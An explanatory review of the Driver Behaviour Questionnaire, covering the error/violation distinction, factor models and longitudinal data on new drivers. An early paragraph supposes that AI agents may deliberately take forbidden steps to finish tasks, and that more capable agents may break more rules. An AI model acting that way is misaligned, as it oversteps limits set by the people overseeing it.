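# Errors, Violations, Experience and Crash Risk: The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire and What It Suggests About AI Agents

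## The questionnaire and the distinction it was built to test

The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) is a survey in which drivers rate how often they do various things wrong. Some items describe unintended errors, such as failing to see a cyclist, and others describe deliberate rule-breaking, such as ignoring the speed limit late at night. The psychologist James Reason and his colleagues developed the survey in the late 1980s, and it became known through *Errors and violations on the roads* (Reason, Manstead and colleagues, 1990). *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) describes it as probably the most widely used self-report questionnaire in research on driver behaviour.

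People often summarize the research that followed in three claims that are not equally well supported: experienced drivers make fewer errors, they commit more violations, and violations predict crashes better than errors do. Reported errors, for example, hardly fall in the first years of driving.

The sentence is relevant to AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or code) because their failures seem to divide in a similar way. An agent can misread a file, or, to get the task done, it can take a step that its instructions forbid. If the pattern found in drivers also held for agents, more capable agents would make fewer errors and break more rules, and their rule-breaking would predict serious harm better than their errors would.

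### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason uses a short series of questions to sort human failures by what the person intended. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, it was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but did not achieve its aim, it was probably a mistake, because the plan was inadequate. "Error" covers slips, lapses and mistakes. The table shows violations beside them as a separate category.

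| Kind | What happens | Driving example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The plan is sound, but attention fails while the driver carries it out | Switching on the wipers instead of the headlights |
| Lapse | The plan is sound, but memory fails | Forgetting where the car is in a car park |
| Mistake | The driver does what he or she planned, and the plan is wrong | Pulling out to overtake after underestimating the speed of an oncoming car |
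| Violation | The driver deliberately departs from a practice believed necessary for safety | Crossing a junction knowing that the lights have turned red |

Reason's questions do not identify violations. A driver who speeds through a town to save five minutes, and does save them, intended to act, acted as planned and achieved the aim, so by those tests nothing went wrong. Calling the speeding unsafe requires a standard outside the driver's own intentions, either a rule or an accepted practice. *Are women better drivers than men?* (Meadows and Stradling, 2000) quotes the 1990 definition, which includes such a standard by defining a violation as a deliberate deviation from practices that people believe necessary for operating a hazardous system safely.

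"Deliberate" applies only to the deviation. A speeding driver means to speed but not to crash. If the driver speeds unintentionally, for example because they misread the sign and thought the limit was higher, the act is an error. If the driver intends both to speed and to crash, it is sabotage or assault, which Reason classifies separately. A driver who breaks a rule on purpose, wrongly believing it is safe to do so in that spot, commits a violation that also involves a mistake.

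Meadows and Stradling warn that "violations" has a different legal meaning in the United States, where it refers to the offences for which the police have caught a driver. American police figures that de Winter and colleagues reproduce show speeding offences falling with age, while offences at signs and signals stay about level after 30. They attribute this to older drivers often missing a sign or signal because their eyesight and divided attention have declined. The police record these as violations, although they are errors in the DBQ's terms.

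### Why violations entered the theory

Until the mid-1980s, research on human failure in accidents dealt mainly with errors made by individuals, which it explained as failures in processing information. A person forms a plan, remembers it until the right moment, carries it out, and occasionally checks that it is on course, and any of these stages can fail. A driver who changes lanes without looking in the mirror may never have thought of looking, may have meant to look and forgotten, or may have skipped the step while reaching for the indicator.

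The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 did not fit this account well. Reason traces his interest in violations to it in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book. He finds mistakes by the people who planned the experiment there and one serious slip, when an operator let the reactor's power fall below the required level. But he also finds a series of ill-judged, deliberate departures from safety procedure just before the explosions. The operators wanted to keep conditions right for repeated tests of a voltage generator, a safety device meant to power the emergency cooling pumps during a power failure for the two or three minutes before the standby diesels could take over. They disabled protective systems to serve that goal, a choice that no failure of attention or memory explains.

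Reason interprets the Zeebrugge disaster of March 1987 similarly. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour with its bow doors open, against shipping regulations, and capsized. Two officers had to supervise three operations in widely separated places. The master could not see the doors and assumed they were closed because nobody had reported otherwise. Management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. Reason thinks that both crews had probably broken the same sort of rule before without harm, which would have made the danger easy to discount.

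Explaining these cases required an account of people's motives and of the organisation around them. Reason and colleagues therefore argued that errors and violations may need different remedies. They traced errors to how an individual processes information, and violations to social and motivational factors. A larger, better-lit stop sign helps a driver who would otherwise have missed it, but not one who saw the old sign and kept going.

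Reason later advised changing working conditions so that errors become rarer and easier to recover from. For violations, he put less weight on penalties and more on making compliance worthwhile, which often means fixing the rule. For example, British Rail forbade shunters to stand between moving wagons, but some couplings were so short that they could be joined only when the wagons met and their buffers were compressed. To join those wagons right away, a shunter had to break the rule, and training in attention would not have changed that.

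He also cites a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in violating: how likely people thought they were to violate, what opportunities they saw, how skilled and powerful they felt, and how well the work had been planned. A model based on the assumption that people comply only under supervision and threat of punishment accounted for 20%, and adding it to the first raised the total only to 67%. The 64% figure is somewhat suspect because the first factor is people's own forecast of the behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

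### The instrument

The original DBQ has 50 items. Drivers answer each on a six-point scale from 0 ("never") to 5 ("nearly all the time"), according to the University of Bologna's *DBQ* page. Meadows and Stradling give examples from the Manchester surveys that grew out of it. The lapses include trying to pull away from traffic lights in third gear and taking the wrong lane at a roundabout. The errors include narrowly avoiding a collision after missing a give-way sign, and braking too hard on a slippery road. The violations include driving right up behind another car to make its driver hurry or move over, and driving while aware that one may be over the alcohol limit.

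Most of the violation items state what the driver knew or intended: the driver crosses the junction *knowing* the lights have changed, or drives *even though* he or she realises the risk of being over the limit. Error items use verbs like "fail to see" and "underestimate". Only the driver knows what he or she intended, so the driver decides whether running a red light last week belongs under one item or the other. The answers therefore depend on memory and candour. Reason and colleagues also acknowledged in 1990 that such ratings are at best ordinal. They can rank drivers roughly from less to more, but a 4 does not mean twice as many incidents as a 2.

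The names of the scales also fit the theory only loosely. Switching on the wrong control is a slip by Reason's definition, but it is on the "lapses" scale. The "errors" scale includes both failures of attention, such as failing to see a sign, and misjudgements of speed, which are closer to mistakes. The two scales differ mostly in danger, since items on the errors scale could put someone in hospital, while lapses are mainly a nuisance to the driver.

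### The 1990 study

Reason and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 520 drivers to find out whether errors and violations are distinct, or whether bad drivers do more of both. They tested this with factor analysis, which starts from correlations.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together across people. To compute it, researchers express each score as its distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), multiply each person's two distances, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and +1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. De Winter and colleagues, for instance, report *r* = −.44 between age and violations in a survey of 1,657 drivers. On a straight-line prediction, a driver one standard deviation older than average would score 0.44 standard deviations below average on violations. Squaring *r* gives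 the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, here about 19%, so even a correlation that psychologists would call strong leaves most of the differences between drivers unexplained. The correlation between age and violations is zero-order, meaning that nothing else is held constant.

Fifty items produce 1,225 correlations between pairs, too many to read by eye. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for them. In the simplest version with two factors, the model for each item is

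answer = *a* × (first factor) + *b* × (second factor) + remainder,

where *a* and *b* are the item's "loadings" and the remainder is whatever belongs to that item alone. If speeding, tailgating and jumping red lights all load heavily on one factor and hardly on the other, while missed signs and misjudged gaps do the reverse, the items fall into two groups. Reason and colleagues used a close relative, principal component analysis, which builds weighted sums of the items so that the first sum captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible, the second as much as possible of what is left, and so on. In both methods the computer supplies the numbers, while the researcher decides how many factors to keep and what to call them.

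They kept three, and called them violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations had come apart from the rest, as the theory required. The errors had also split, roughly by how dangerous they were, which the theory had not required. (Later researchers have settled on anything from two factors to four or more.)

A factor shows which answers go together but not why. People who admit to speeding may also admit to tailgating because one disposition causes both, because they are frank about misbehaviour in general, or because the items on deliberate acts are worded similarly. Reason and colleagues therefore also looked at who scored high on each factor. If errors and violations have different causes, different people should be prone to each.

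Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women. Women reported more harmless lapses than men, though the abstract adds that they may simply have been more honest. The paper concluded only that the findings were consistent with errors and violations having different psychological mechanisms, which seems suitably cautious for a survey that did not measure attention or motive directly.

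Later data support the findings on violations. De Winter and colleagues cite a second large sample, of 3,908 drivers, in which violations correlated with age at −.46. In the Manchester surveys that Meadows and Stradling describe, about 40% of men and 20% of women were high violators. Among drivers aged 17 to 25, over 50% of men and nearly 40% of women were, though about one young man in five was a low violator.

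The finding that errors stay level with age is less secure. In *Aberrant driving behaviour*, Blockley and Hartley (1995) repeated the study with 135 drivers in Western Australia and found that the young reported dangerous errors more often as well. The sample is small, but even a level average could hide some errors becoming more common with age and others less common. Reason writes that failures to retrieve a name or word become more common with age, while other slips and lapses are, to his surprise, more common among the young.

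### Age is not experience

The 1990 study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they learned, so these findings do not show the effect of experience. A driver of 50 has usually held a licence for much longer than a driver of 20, but also has different responsibilities and friends, and probably makes different kinds of journey. Reason attributes the decline in violations to a growing sense of one's own frailty, family ties, and a circle of people who no longer admire rule-breaking, not to practice at driving. If age were taken as a stand-in for experience, the findings would imply that experienced drivers commit *fewer* violations, the reverse of the popular summary.

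Differences that occur together in this way are confounded, and they are common in driving research. Meadows and Stradling put average annual mileage in Britain at around 12,000 for men and 8,000 for women, so an unadjusted comparison of men's and women's crashes partly reflects how far they drive. Meadows and Stradling also borrow an example in which traffic moves faster on motorways than in towns, yet motorways have far fewer crashes per mile. Data pooled from all roads would therefore show fewer crashes per mile where traffic is faster, although on any given kind of road faster driving means more crashes.

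The usual tool for this problem is regression with controls. The researcher fits an equation such as

crashes = constant + *b*₁ × violations + *b*₂ × errors + *b*₃ × age + *b*₄ × sex + *b*₅ × miles + remainder,

and the fitting procedure picks the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the data. The weight *b*₁ then estimates how many more crashes go with one extra point on violations among drivers who are alike in errors, age, sex and mileage. Researchers often rescale the weights into standard deviations and write them as β, which makes them easier to compare with one another.

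Regression adjusts only for what the researcher measured, and only as well as it was measured. When two predictors overlap, as errors and violations do in drivers who report a lot of both, each one's weight reflects only what it adds to the other. A small weight for errors can therefore mean that errors hardly matter, or that the violations score already contains most of the same information.

Age and years of driving are especially strongly correlated, because most people in countries like Britain learn to drive when young. Samples therefore include few 50-year-old beginners, so it is hard to estimate the two effects separately. Surveying the same people repeatedly from the day they pass the test works better, because they gain experience quickly while aging little.

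## Whether errors and violations separate in the data

The DBQ has no official scoring system. In *The measurement invariance of the Driver Behavior Questionnaire*, Mattsson (2015) reports versions with nine to more than a hundred items, and analyses with one to seven factors. Blockley and Hartley's Australian replication, *Aberrant driving behaviour*, found three factors, as Reason and colleagues had in 1990. But Blockley and Hartley called theirs general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations, with no separate factor for harmless lapses.

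Much of the later argument concerns a 27-item version of the questionnaire, with eight ordinary violations (rule-breaking such as speeding), three aggressive violations (hostile acts such as chasing another driver), eight errors and eight lapses. According to *Measuring errors and violations on the road* (Rowe, Roman and colleagues, 2014), researchers kept the eight items that loaded most heavily on each of the three original factors, and later added three about aggression. This selection favours a clean split because it removed the items that fitted no group well.

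### Two, three or four factors

Researchers compare rival groupings with confirmatory factor analysis. They decide in advance which items belong to which factor, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between items. When two items belong to the same factor, their predicted correlation is the product of their loadings. If speeding loads .6 on a violations factor and racing away from traffic lights loads .5, the predicted correlation is .30. When the items belong to different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors. If missing a sign loads .5 on an errors factor that correlates .4 with violations, the predicted correlation between speeding and missing a sign is .6 × .5 × .4 = .12. If the observed correlation is .30, the model's prediction for that pair is much too low.

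The comparative fit index (CFI) summarizes these misses. It measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which no items are related. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least .90.

Rowe and colleagues fitted such models to answers from 12,012 drivers in the Cohort II study, a British survey that followed new drivers for up to three years after they passed their test. Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)* with 2,292 Spanish drivers aged 18 to 79, after adding two items on using a phone while driving.

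| Factors in the model | CFI, new British drivers at six months | CFI, Spanish drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One: everything together | .76 | .96 |
| Two: violations; errors with lapses | .83 | .97 |
| Three: violations; errors; lapses | .85 | not tested |
| Four: ordinary violations; aggressive violations; errors; lapses | .90 | .98 |

Four factors fit best in both countries. The two columns can't be compared with each other because the Spanish study used an estimation method designed for ranked answers, which usually gives higher values. Even so, a single factor passes the usual standard in Spain, which is striking. The four-factor model also has an advantage because a two-factor model is a special case of it, in which two pairs of factors correlate perfectly. Allowing four factors can therefore hardly make the fit worse.

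De Winter and colleagues prefer a two-factor solution because they find it the easiest to interpret and the most general. Errors and violations appear as broad groupings in almost every version of the questionnaire, even when researchers divide them further. The two factors also match a distinction psychologists draw elsewhere between what people can do and what they are willing to do, as when researchers who study work performance separate ability from motivation.

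The two-factor and four-factor views can be reconciled in a model with two levels. In 2004 Lajunen, Parker and Summala fitted one in which a broad violations factor covers ordinary and aggressive violations, and a broad factor for failures of thinking covers errors and lapses. It fitted well in British, Dutch and Finnish samples, and a similar model fits the Spanish data about as well as four separate factors do. Studying whether chasing other drivers has different causes from speeding requires the finer division, but the two broad factors are enough for comparing errors with violations.

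### Do the scales mean the same thing to different drivers?

Mattsson's main objection concerns comparisons between groups. Suppose young Finns score higher on violations than young Irish drivers. That tells us something about their driving only if the questionnaire works the same way in both countries, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers test for it in four steps, each stricter than the one before:

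1. The same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
2. Each item has the same loading, so that it is equally good evidence of the underlying tendency.
3. Drivers with the same underlying tendency give the same average answer. This fails if, say, speeding is more embarrassing to admit in one country.
4. Each item contains the same amount of variation that has nothing to do with the factor.

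Most DBQ studies add up or average the answers on each scale. Mattsson argues that comparing these scores between groups requires all four steps.

Mattsson tested 1,051 Finnish and 816 Irish drivers aged 18 to 25. A four-factor model again fit better than models with two or three factors, but it fit poorly in both countries, and he still rejected it at the first step after making two changes. The Irish answers grouped roughly as expected. Among the Finns, overtaking on the inside, forcing a way into another lane, racing from the lights and crossing on red grouped with the aggressive acts. Mattsson suggests that young Finns see these as hostility towards another driver more than as rule-breaking. Errors and lapses grouped similarly in both countries, but he thought only the errors scale might allow the countries' averages to be compared, and only with a statistical correction.

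It is hard to attribute any difference between the Finnish and Irish drivers to nationality, because the two samples were recruited differently. The Finns were drawn at random from the licence register, while the Irish came from one college and from online forums, many of them about cars. People who discuss cars for pleasure may well think about traffic rules differently from other drivers.

Mattsson had already argued in 2012 that the factors differ between age groups and between men and women. *Small sample sizes, overextraction and unrealistic expectations* (2013), a commentary by de Winter, disputes this. "Overextraction" means keeping more factors than the data can support, so the extra ones reflect chance or a few similarly worded items. De Winter counts any factors beyond two as overextraction. Mattsson replies that two factors may be convenient for combining many studies without being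 the best description of any one of them.

The instability Mattsson found is mostly in how violations divide into ordinary and aggressive acts, and a broad violations score does not depend on that division. His concern about averages is harder to answer. If three years on the road change what a driver counts as "disregarding" a speed limit, the driver's score can change even if their driving does not.

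### Why the two scores rise together

Drivers who report more violations also tend to report more errors. Rowe and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by de Winter and Dodou in which the correlation ranges from .3 to .7 across studies, so the two scores share between 9% and 49% of their variation. If errors come from limits of attention and violations from motives, it is not obvious why the two should be correlated.

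One explanation is response style. Some people tick "hardly ever" for every item while others tick "occasionally", and some are franker than others. These habits create a correlation between any two scales that the same people fill in, an effect researchers call common method variance. In the Spanish data, scores on a driving-anger questionnaire correlate .30 with ordinary violations and .31 with errors. Anger should have more to do with breaking rules than with failing to see a pedestrian, so the similar correlations may partly reflect response style, although angry drivers may also pay less attention.

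Exposure could also explain why errors and violations correlate, since people who drive more have more chances to commit both. Personal traits are another possible explanation. Rowe and colleagues give the example of hyperactivity, which combines inattention with impulsiveness. Inattention would lead to errors and impulsiveness to violations, so a hyperactive driver would score high on both even though the two have different psychological causes.

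To separate what all the items share from what is particular to each group, Rowe and colleagues used a bifactor model:

answer = *g* × (general factor) + *s* × (specific factor) + remainder.

Every item has a loading *g* on one general factor and a loading *s* on the factor for its own scale. At six months, speeding on motorways has *g* = .39 and *s* = .56, and speeding on residential roads has *g* = .50 and *s* = .48. Their predicted correlation is .39 × .50 + .56 × .48, or about .46, and more than half of that comes from the violations factor. Failing to notice people crossing a side street, which is on the errors scale, has *g* = .53. It shares only the general factor with residential speeding, so their predicted correlation is .50 × .53, or about .27.

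This model fits better than any in the table, with a CFI of .94 at every survey once the two violations factors can correlate. Speeding and racing from the lights form a strong group of their own, but errors hardly form one. The highest loading on the specific errors factor at six months is .25, and only three of the eight errors load reliably on it in all four surveys. Most of the errors load heavily on the general factor instead. Violations therefore share a good deal beyond what all 27 items have in common, while errors share little.

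It is less clear what the general factor measures. It correlates only .12 with reported mileage, so distance driven probably explains little of the overlap. Drivers who score high on it report more crashes. With age, sex, mileage and the other factors held constant, a score one standard deviation higher goes with 21% higher odds of reporting more crashes, compared with 15% for ordinary violations. Rowe and colleagues argue from this that the factor is not only response style. But the crashes were reported in the same questionnaires, and a driver who is frank about near misses may also be frank about collisions, so this evidence cannot rule out response style. In a 12-item version, estimated scores on the general factor also correlate .55 with those on the specific factor for lapses, although the two should be uncorrelated under the model.

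### Violations that lead to errors

The correlation might also arise because one act causes another. A driver who speeds has less time to look and so misses more. Mattsson (2019), in *Network models of driver behavior*, argues that factor models exclude this possibility because they explain every answer by an underlying tendency. He also finds such explanations circular. If "violation-proneness" means only that someone tends to break rules, it cannot explain why they do. A single violations score can also hide large differences between drivers. A hot-tempered driver who breaks rules only when provoked may have the same total as a calm one who occasionally speeds and pushes in.

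Mattsson therefore built a network from the Cohort II answers of 1,173 drivers who had completed all four surveys. Two behaviours are linked in the network if they still correlate when all the others are held constant, and a statistical penalty removes weak links. Violations and errors occupy different regions of the network, but several links cross between them. Drivers who speed in residential areas are more likely to follow too closely, and those who follow too closely are more likely to have to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. Drivers who cross on red are also more likely to fail to notice pedestrians. Mattsson offers these links as hypotheses about causes. He accepts that a link may also reflect similarly worded questions or an unmeasured common cause, and that the assumption that there are no underlying tendencies is very strong.

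Some of the crossing links depend on how the items are labelled. Mattsson counts following too closely as an error, while Rowe and colleagues, using the same survey, count it as an ordinary violation. The item describes driving so close to the car in front that you could not stop in an emergency, without specifying whether you do so knowingly or deliberately. It has the highest loading of all 27 items on the general factor at six months. The item about pulling out of a junction so far that another driver has to let you in is also ambiguous. It is on the violations scale, but in Cohort II it barely loads on the specific factor for ordinary violations, and Mattsson had to move it to the errors factor in his Finnish and Irish data. A careless driver and a pushy one could both truthfully answer "quite often" to either item, so questions like these probably account for part of the overlap between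 the scales.

### Evidence that the scales measure different things

De Winter and colleagues collect evidence that the error and violation scales relate differently to other measures, which would not happen if both measured only a willingness to admit faults. In one study of 101 people, sensation seeking (a taste for novel and intense experiences) correlated .29 with violations and −.07 with errors. With so few people, each figure could be off by about .2 in either direction. In another study, scores on hazard-perception tests, which measure how well people spot developing dangers, correlated about .35 with errors and about .10 with violations.

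The two results are more convincing together than either is alone. Error scores are less stable than violation scores. When 134 Spanish drivers repeated the questionnaire after four weeks, the reliability coefficient was .58 for errors and .83 for ordinary violations. Noise weakens all of a score's correlations, so it could explain why errors have no relation to sensation seeking, but not why they are more strongly related to hazard perception than violations are.

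Fifty people recently caught driving under the influence had a median violations score of 24.5, compared with 17 for 106 non-offenders, but the two groups did not differ reliably on errors. Violations scores were also higher among drivers recorded driving faster, but error scores were not.

Sex differences also support separating errors from violations, with exceptions. In de Winter and Dodou's meta-analysis, men report more violations than women and slightly fewer errors. Storie's 1977 study of at-fault crashes found a similar pattern without relying on questionnaires. 25% of the men and 12% of the women had been going too fast for the conditions, while women appeared nearly twice as often as men among drivers whose errors reflected a lack of skill. De Winter and colleagues attribute such differences partly to men having driven more.

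In the Spanish sample, however, men score slightly higher on errors as well, at 0.80 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 5. Women score higher on lapses, at 1.22 against 1.11. Averaging the two scales would give women a very slightly higher score, so studies may disagree partly because some combine errors with lapses and others don't. The difference in ordinary violations is much larger, with men at 1.23 and women at 0.98.

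### Counting failures in a simulator

A driving simulator can record failures without relying on drivers to remember or admit them. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) analysed the records of 520 Dutch learners who had completed the same 15 simulator lessons. Software counted 52 kinds of failure, such as driving more than 5 km/h too fast or drifting too far from the middle of the lane. Factor analysis again produced two groups. One contained speeding, following within a second of the car in front, and misusing the clutch. The other contained poor steering, failing to hold a set speed, stalling and choosing the wrong gear. The researchers called the first group violations and the second errors because they resembled the DBQ's factors, although the software could not record drivers' intentions.

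Here the two factors correlate at −.10, so learners who committed more violations made, if anything, slightly fewer errors. Faster learners committed many more violations (*r* = .71) and somewhat fewer errors (*r* = −.24), even though they completed more tasks in the same time and so had more chances to fail. The rule-breakers may have been more skilful drivers. For example, Dutch instructors teach learners to be in the right gear before a bend and not to press the clutch while slowing down in it, because using the clutch there makes the turn harder. Learners who broke this rule tended to keep to their lane better. The researchers suggest that good control of the car made the extra difficulty easier to handle.

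The negative correlation between errors and violations is too small to be strong evidence, and sex differences may explain all of it. Men scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than women on violations and lower on errors by about the same amount. Those differences alone would produce a correlation of roughly −.14, so errors and violations were probably almost unrelated within each sex. The two factors also explain only 12% of the variation in failures. One statistical criterion favoured eight factors, but the researchers rejected that solution because they could not interpret it.

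Still, a correlation near zero is well below the .3 to .7 that questionnaires produce, which suggests that some of the overlap in the DBQ comes from drivers reporting on themselves. The comparison can't show how much, because the simulator mostly counted failures to control the car, while the DBQ's errors are mostly failures to see or judge something. Learners in a simulator, who risk neither injury nor a fine, may also break different rules from drivers on a real road.

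The questionnaire results therefore support treating errors and violations as two related tendencies that every driver has to some degree, rather than sorting drivers into those who make errors and those who commit violations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .3 between the two scores means that about 60% of drivers who are above average on violations are also above average on errors. At a correlation of .7, about 75% are.

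## How errors and violations change with driving experience

Surveys of new drivers support the usual claim that violations rise with experience, but they give much weaker support to the accompanying claim that errors fall. In the largest survey, reported errors rise slightly during the years when crash risk falls steeply.

### Age and early experience work in opposite directions

Across the whole adult age range, older drivers report far fewer violations. But people who have held a licence for a few years score somewhat higher on violations than people who have just passed the test. De Winter and colleagues cite several surveys for this early increase, including Bjørnskau and Sagberg's from 2005 and De Craen's from 2010, and add that traffic citations show the same increase.

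These findings are compatible because experience changes most early on, so violations can rise for a few years and then fall for decades. A 50-year-old driver will usually report fewer violations than an 18-year-old beginner, even though the beginner will probably report more at 21 than at 18.

Official records show the early rise too. *Novice drivers' individual trajectories of driver behavior over the first three years* (Roman, Poulter and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of more than 13,000 new drivers in Michigan, whose traffic offences increased over their first three years. Offence records don't depend on drivers' memory or honesty, though the police have more chances to catch people who drive more. In a British survey of almost 1,000 young drivers, those who had held a licence longer also had slightly riskier attitudes to violations (*r* = .13).

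### What Cohort II found

Cohort II is the main source on early change because its researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly for up to three years. According to Wells and Baughan's *Cohort study of learner and novice drivers II*, the researchers planned to contact 8,000 practical driving test candidates every three months from November 2001 to May 2005. Those who passed would get questionnaires 6, 12, 24 and 36 months later. The sample began with 42,851 learners, and 63% of respondents were women, according to the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*.

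Of the 12,012 new drivers who provided data, 10,064 did so at six months, 7,450 at one year, 4,189 at two years and 2,765 at three. The Department for Transport gives the last figure as just under 2,000. Some people stopped replying, but many never received the later questionnaires because the study ended before they had been driving long enough.

Wells and colleagues published the main results in 2008. According to Roman and colleagues' summary, ordinary and aggressive violations both became more frequent over the three years, among men and women and among younger and older beginners. Errors and lapses stayed about the same or rose slightly. Wells and colleagues did not formally test these trends, so the smaller ones could be due to chance.

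Comparing average scores at six months and three years can also mislead if the group of respondents has changed. If the least careful drivers are the most likely to stop answering the questionnaires, the average violation score will fall even if nobody drives differently.

### Following each driver's scores

Roman and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating a separate trend for each driver. They used the 1,148 Cohort II drivers who had reported their mileage at all four surveys, and proceeded as follows:

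1. They used a four-factor model to check that the questionnaire worked in the same way each time. The model fit well (CFI = .94), which meets the first three of Mattsson's four conditions for comparing scores.
2. They used this model to estimate each driver's ordinary violations, aggressive violations, errors and lapses (which they call slips) at each survey. The scores are in standard deviations from the average at six months.
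3. They fitted a straight line to each driver's four scores on each scale:

score = starting level + slope × *t* + *b* × miles driven + remainder.

Here *t* counts half-years since the first survey, so the four surveys fall at *t* = 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each driver has their own starting level and slope. The mileage weight *b* is the same for all drivers but can differ between surveys. A positive average slope means scores tended to rise more than mileage would explain.

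The average slope was positive on all four scales, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them (*p* < .01).

| Scale | Average slope, divided by the standard deviation of slopes | Approximate rise from six months to three years, in standard deviations of the score | Estimated share of drivers whose scores fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary violations | .60 | 0.42 | 27% |
| Aggressive violations | .46 | 0.26 | 32% |
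| Errors | .26 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Lapses | .43 | 0.23 | 33% |

The first column of figures comes directly from the growth models. The second is an estimate from the slopes of the driver groups described below, weighted by group size. The third assumes that individual slopes follow a bell curve.

These changes are modest. A driver whose violations score was average at six months and rose by the typical amount would, at three years, score higher than about 66% of drivers did at six months. For errors, the figure is about 58%. The rise in errors is small, but the usual summary is that errors fall with experience.

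Higher mileage explains little of the increase. At six months, mileage was not reliably related to any of the scores, and later, drivers with mileage one standard deviation higher scored at most 0.07 standard deviations higher. Ageing is also unlikely to explain the rise in violations, because older beginners in this sample tended to report fewer of them.

The length of time drivers had to remember might matter more. Each questionnaire asked about the time since the previous one, so the last two covered a year each and the earlier ones only six months. Someone who misses a give-way sign about once a year could truthfully answer "never" for the first six months and "hardly ever" for a full year. The mileage adjustment may not remove this effect, since it doesn't account for how people interpret words like "hardly ever".

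The check on the questionnaire has a similar limit. It can detect a change that affects some items more than others, for example if speeding becomes less embarrassing to admit but tailgating does not. But if drivers became a little franker about everything, all the scores would rise together, and the check couldn't distinguish this from a real change in behaviour.

### No group of drivers improved

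The average violations score can hide opposite trends among drivers. Roman and colleagues considered the possibility that a small group drives very dangerously at first but soon improves, while everyone else slowly gets worse. Crashes would then fall even as the average score rose.

To look for such a group, they sorted drivers into classes whose members share a starting score and a rate of change. For ordinary violations, a two-class model put 73% of drivers in a low-scoring class and 27% in a higher one, and scores rose in both. Adding a third class separated out the 6% of drivers with the highest scores, which started about two standard deviations above average and rose fastest. Scores did not decline in any class on any scale.

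Errors come closest to an exception. In the two-class model, 76% of drivers were in a low-error class with no significant rise, while the other 24% started about one standard deviation above average and rose by roughly another 0.7. The model assigns drivers to classes using all four surveys, so a driver whose errors rose is more likely to be placed in the higher class. The two classes therefore don't establish that error-prone beginners get worse while most others hold steady. In the growth model, errors did not rise reliably faster among drivers who started with more of them (*r* = .07).

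Some drivers may have improved even though there was no distinct improving class. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 40% of drivers reported fewer errors over time, as the table shows. Their total decrease was smaller than the total increase among the other drivers.

The classes also help to separate age from experience, because Cohort II's beginners were of different ages. In the two-class model for ordinary violations, the odds of being in the higher class were about 8% lower for each extra year of age, with sex held constant, so a beginner ten years older than another had less than half the odds. Yet violations rose with experience in both classes. Younger beginners also reported more errors, with odds 5% lower for each extra year of age.

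One small study that didn't rely on drivers' answers supports this picture. Roman and colleagues report that Simons-Morton and colleagues (2013) put instruments in the cars of 42 teenage beginners and counted events such as sudden braking and acceleration for 18 months. The teenagers divided into a higher-risk and a lower-risk group, and neither group's rate changed much. Hard braking can follow from an error or a violation, so we can't tell from these counts which of the two stayed level, but poor memory can't explain the steady rate.

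### Evidence that errors do fall

Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız (2022), in *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, write that error scores drop rapidly with experience and then stay fairly level, citing the 2010 meta-analysis by de Winter and Dodou. In 2015, however, de Winter and Dodou, writing with Stanton, described error scores as roughly constant over the first few years and called this an anomaly.

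Lajunen and colleagues' own data support only the half of the summary about violations. They surveyed 1,058 young Finnish drivers once and compared them by lifetime mileage. Mileage correlated .16 with ordinary violations and .22 with aggressive violations, but only .02 with errors and −.02 with lapses. Comparing three mileage groups, the lowest at up to 5,000 km, gave the same result. Drivers with higher mileage rated their handling of the car more highly (*r* = .27) but did not report fewer errors.

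The best evidence for a decline with experience comes from the Netherlands. In *Training for the unexpected*, Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026) studied 2,372 people who had trained on driving simulators between 2008 and 2023. Many reported their violations and errors for both the first year after their driving test and their most recent year.

| Measure | First year | Most recent year |
| --- | --- | --- |
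| Violations, from 0 to 20 | 1.97 | 2.69 |
| Errors, from 0 to 12 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Share who reported a crash | 10% | 8% |

Violations rose by 37% and errors fell by 20%, which matches the usual summary. Both differences are statistically reliable, but the difference in crashes is not.

There are several reasons for caution. The company that makes the simulators wrote the questionnaire, and nobody has validated it independently, so its scores can't be compared directly with the DBQ's. Only three items measure errors, and they agree poorly with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and usually runs from 0 to 1, is .44). That makes the score noisy, but noise is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. Kuipers and colleagues say they compared the same people's scores for both years, but 786 people gave an error score for their first year and 802 for their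 most recent one, so some must have given only one score. The lead author works for the simulator company, though the company stands to gain more from evidence that the training works than from evidence that errors fall with time.

Recall is the more serious problem, because some drivers were describing a first year that had ended long before. Most people expect to have improved since they were beginners, so they may overstate their early mishaps. Cohort II drivers did not have this problem, because they described each period soon after it ended.

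Both studies could also be right. Cohort II stops at three years, while some of the Dutch drivers had held a licence for much longer, so errors may begin to fall only after three years. Kuipers and colleagues found no early fall either. Drivers licensed for less than six months and those licensed for six to twelve months both averaged 1.51 on errors, while the average for violations was 1.74 in the newer group and 2.26 in the other.

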